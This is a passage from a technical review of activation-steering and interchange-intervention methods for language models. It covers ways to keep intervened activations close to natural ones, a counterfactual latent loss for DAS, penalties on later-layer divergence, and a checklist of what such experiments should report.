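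Several papers from 2026 present methods meant to follow the shape of the natural activations more closely. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven answers so that they could steer along the loop of weekdays described earlier. They also started from natural-looking outputs and searched for activations that would produce them. These activations followed the curve fairly closely, with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The curve is therefore less likely to be just an artefact of the fitting method.

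*The Shape of Beliefs* gave a small Llama model numbers drawn from a bell curve and tried to shift the average of its predictions from 300 towards 700. Steering halfway along a straight line gave predictions with the right average but too wide a spread. Steering along the curve of natural activations kept the spread much closer to the original.

Both methods need labelled examples in a known order. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) instead uses unlabelled data to learn the surface on which natural activations lie. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses statistics of natural activations, rather than projection, to find the least disruptive change that moves the activation far enough towards the chosen direction while keeping its length fixed.

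*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* describes a more general method, which uses a diffusion model (a model that learns to remove noise from data) trained on a billion activations. After adding a steering vector, the researchers mix the activation half and half with random noise, and the diffusion model removes the noise in 20 steps. In tests on features, personas and sentiment, this made the text more fluent at the same strength of the intended concept.

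Applying the cleaning step to unsteered activations in Llama 8B raised the language model's loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for a sparse autoencoder. An experiment that uses cleaning therefore needs a control run with cleaning but no steering. The diffusion model also processes each token's activation separately, so it can return an activation that is typical in general but wrong for the sentence.

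### Training the intervention to stay close

Methods such as DAS train an intervention only to produce the right answer, so nothing keeps its activations natural. The counterfactual latent loss, which Grant and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Grant, adds this pressure. Suppose a base run has the values "Spain" and "capital", and the swap should change "Spain" to "Italy". The researcher collects natural activations from prompts about Italy's capital and averages them to get a target. For an overwritten activation h and a target t, the loss is:

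½ × (distance between h and t)² − ½ × (cosine similarity of h and t)

The researcher multiplies this term by a weight and adds it to the usual DAS loss. On the price test described earlier, small weights reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. The existing dataset contained few suitable targets, so the researchers had to generate extra prompts. Generating such prompts may be difficult for variables that rarely occur separately.

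They also tested a version that applies the loss only along the directions DAS is meant to find. The data were artificial activations for ten classes, defined by two correlated features. Training on the new loss alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007 and an accuracy of 99.9%, compared with 0.032 and 99.7% for ordinary DAS. The comparison somewhat favours the new loss, because they kept the version with the smallest distance for the new loss and the version with the highest accuracy for DAS.

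Across 30 alignments trained on some classes and tested on others, lower divergence in training also went with higher accuracy on the new classes (R² = 0.73). The association was modest, with accuracy about 0.3 percentage points lower for each 0.01 increase in divergence. The alignments came from three training methods, so the method itself could have affected both divergence and transfer.

Grant and colleagues warn that reducing divergence doesn't guarantee that an intervention avoids hidden pathways. Their loss reduces harmless divergence as well as harmful divergence. They also tested a version that applies to selected directions, but only in simple settings. Liu and Chen's finding that misleading successes often lie closer to natural activations supports the warning.

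Liu and Chen therefore penalise unnatural activity in later layers instead of at the site. In GPT-2, the penalty reduced the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. When they barred DAS from the directions the model uses, the penalty no longer prevented false successes. The penalty can steer training towards the natural mechanism only if that mechanism is available at the site.

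### What to report

Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence that affects later layers and testing whether the result depends on context. Ferrara also stores a record of every run, including the model, the example, the altered site, the random seed and how long the hook stayed active. To support a claim that a write changes behaviour, it may be enough to report the basic set-up and the size, controls and contexts listed in the table below. A claim about how the model normally works needs every item in the table.

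| What to state | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|
| Model version, number format, exact site and how long the setter stays active | Whether someone else can repeat the experiment |
| Replacement value, with example pairs of source and base prompts | What differs between the two runs besides the variable of interest |
| Size of the change, relative to the stream and to natural differences | Whether the model ever makes a change this large |
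| Distance from natural activations, with a natural-to-natural baseline and the prompts behind it | How unusual the activation is, and compared with what |
| Effect that remains when later neurons stay in their natural range | Whether the result relies on normally silent units |
| Effect at every strength tested, and the data used to choose the final one | Whether the result holds only at one selected setting |
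| Number of random controls, how they were matched, and how close the match was | Whether any disturbance would have done the same |
| Contexts tested, including those where the write failed or caused other changes | How far the result is likely to extend |
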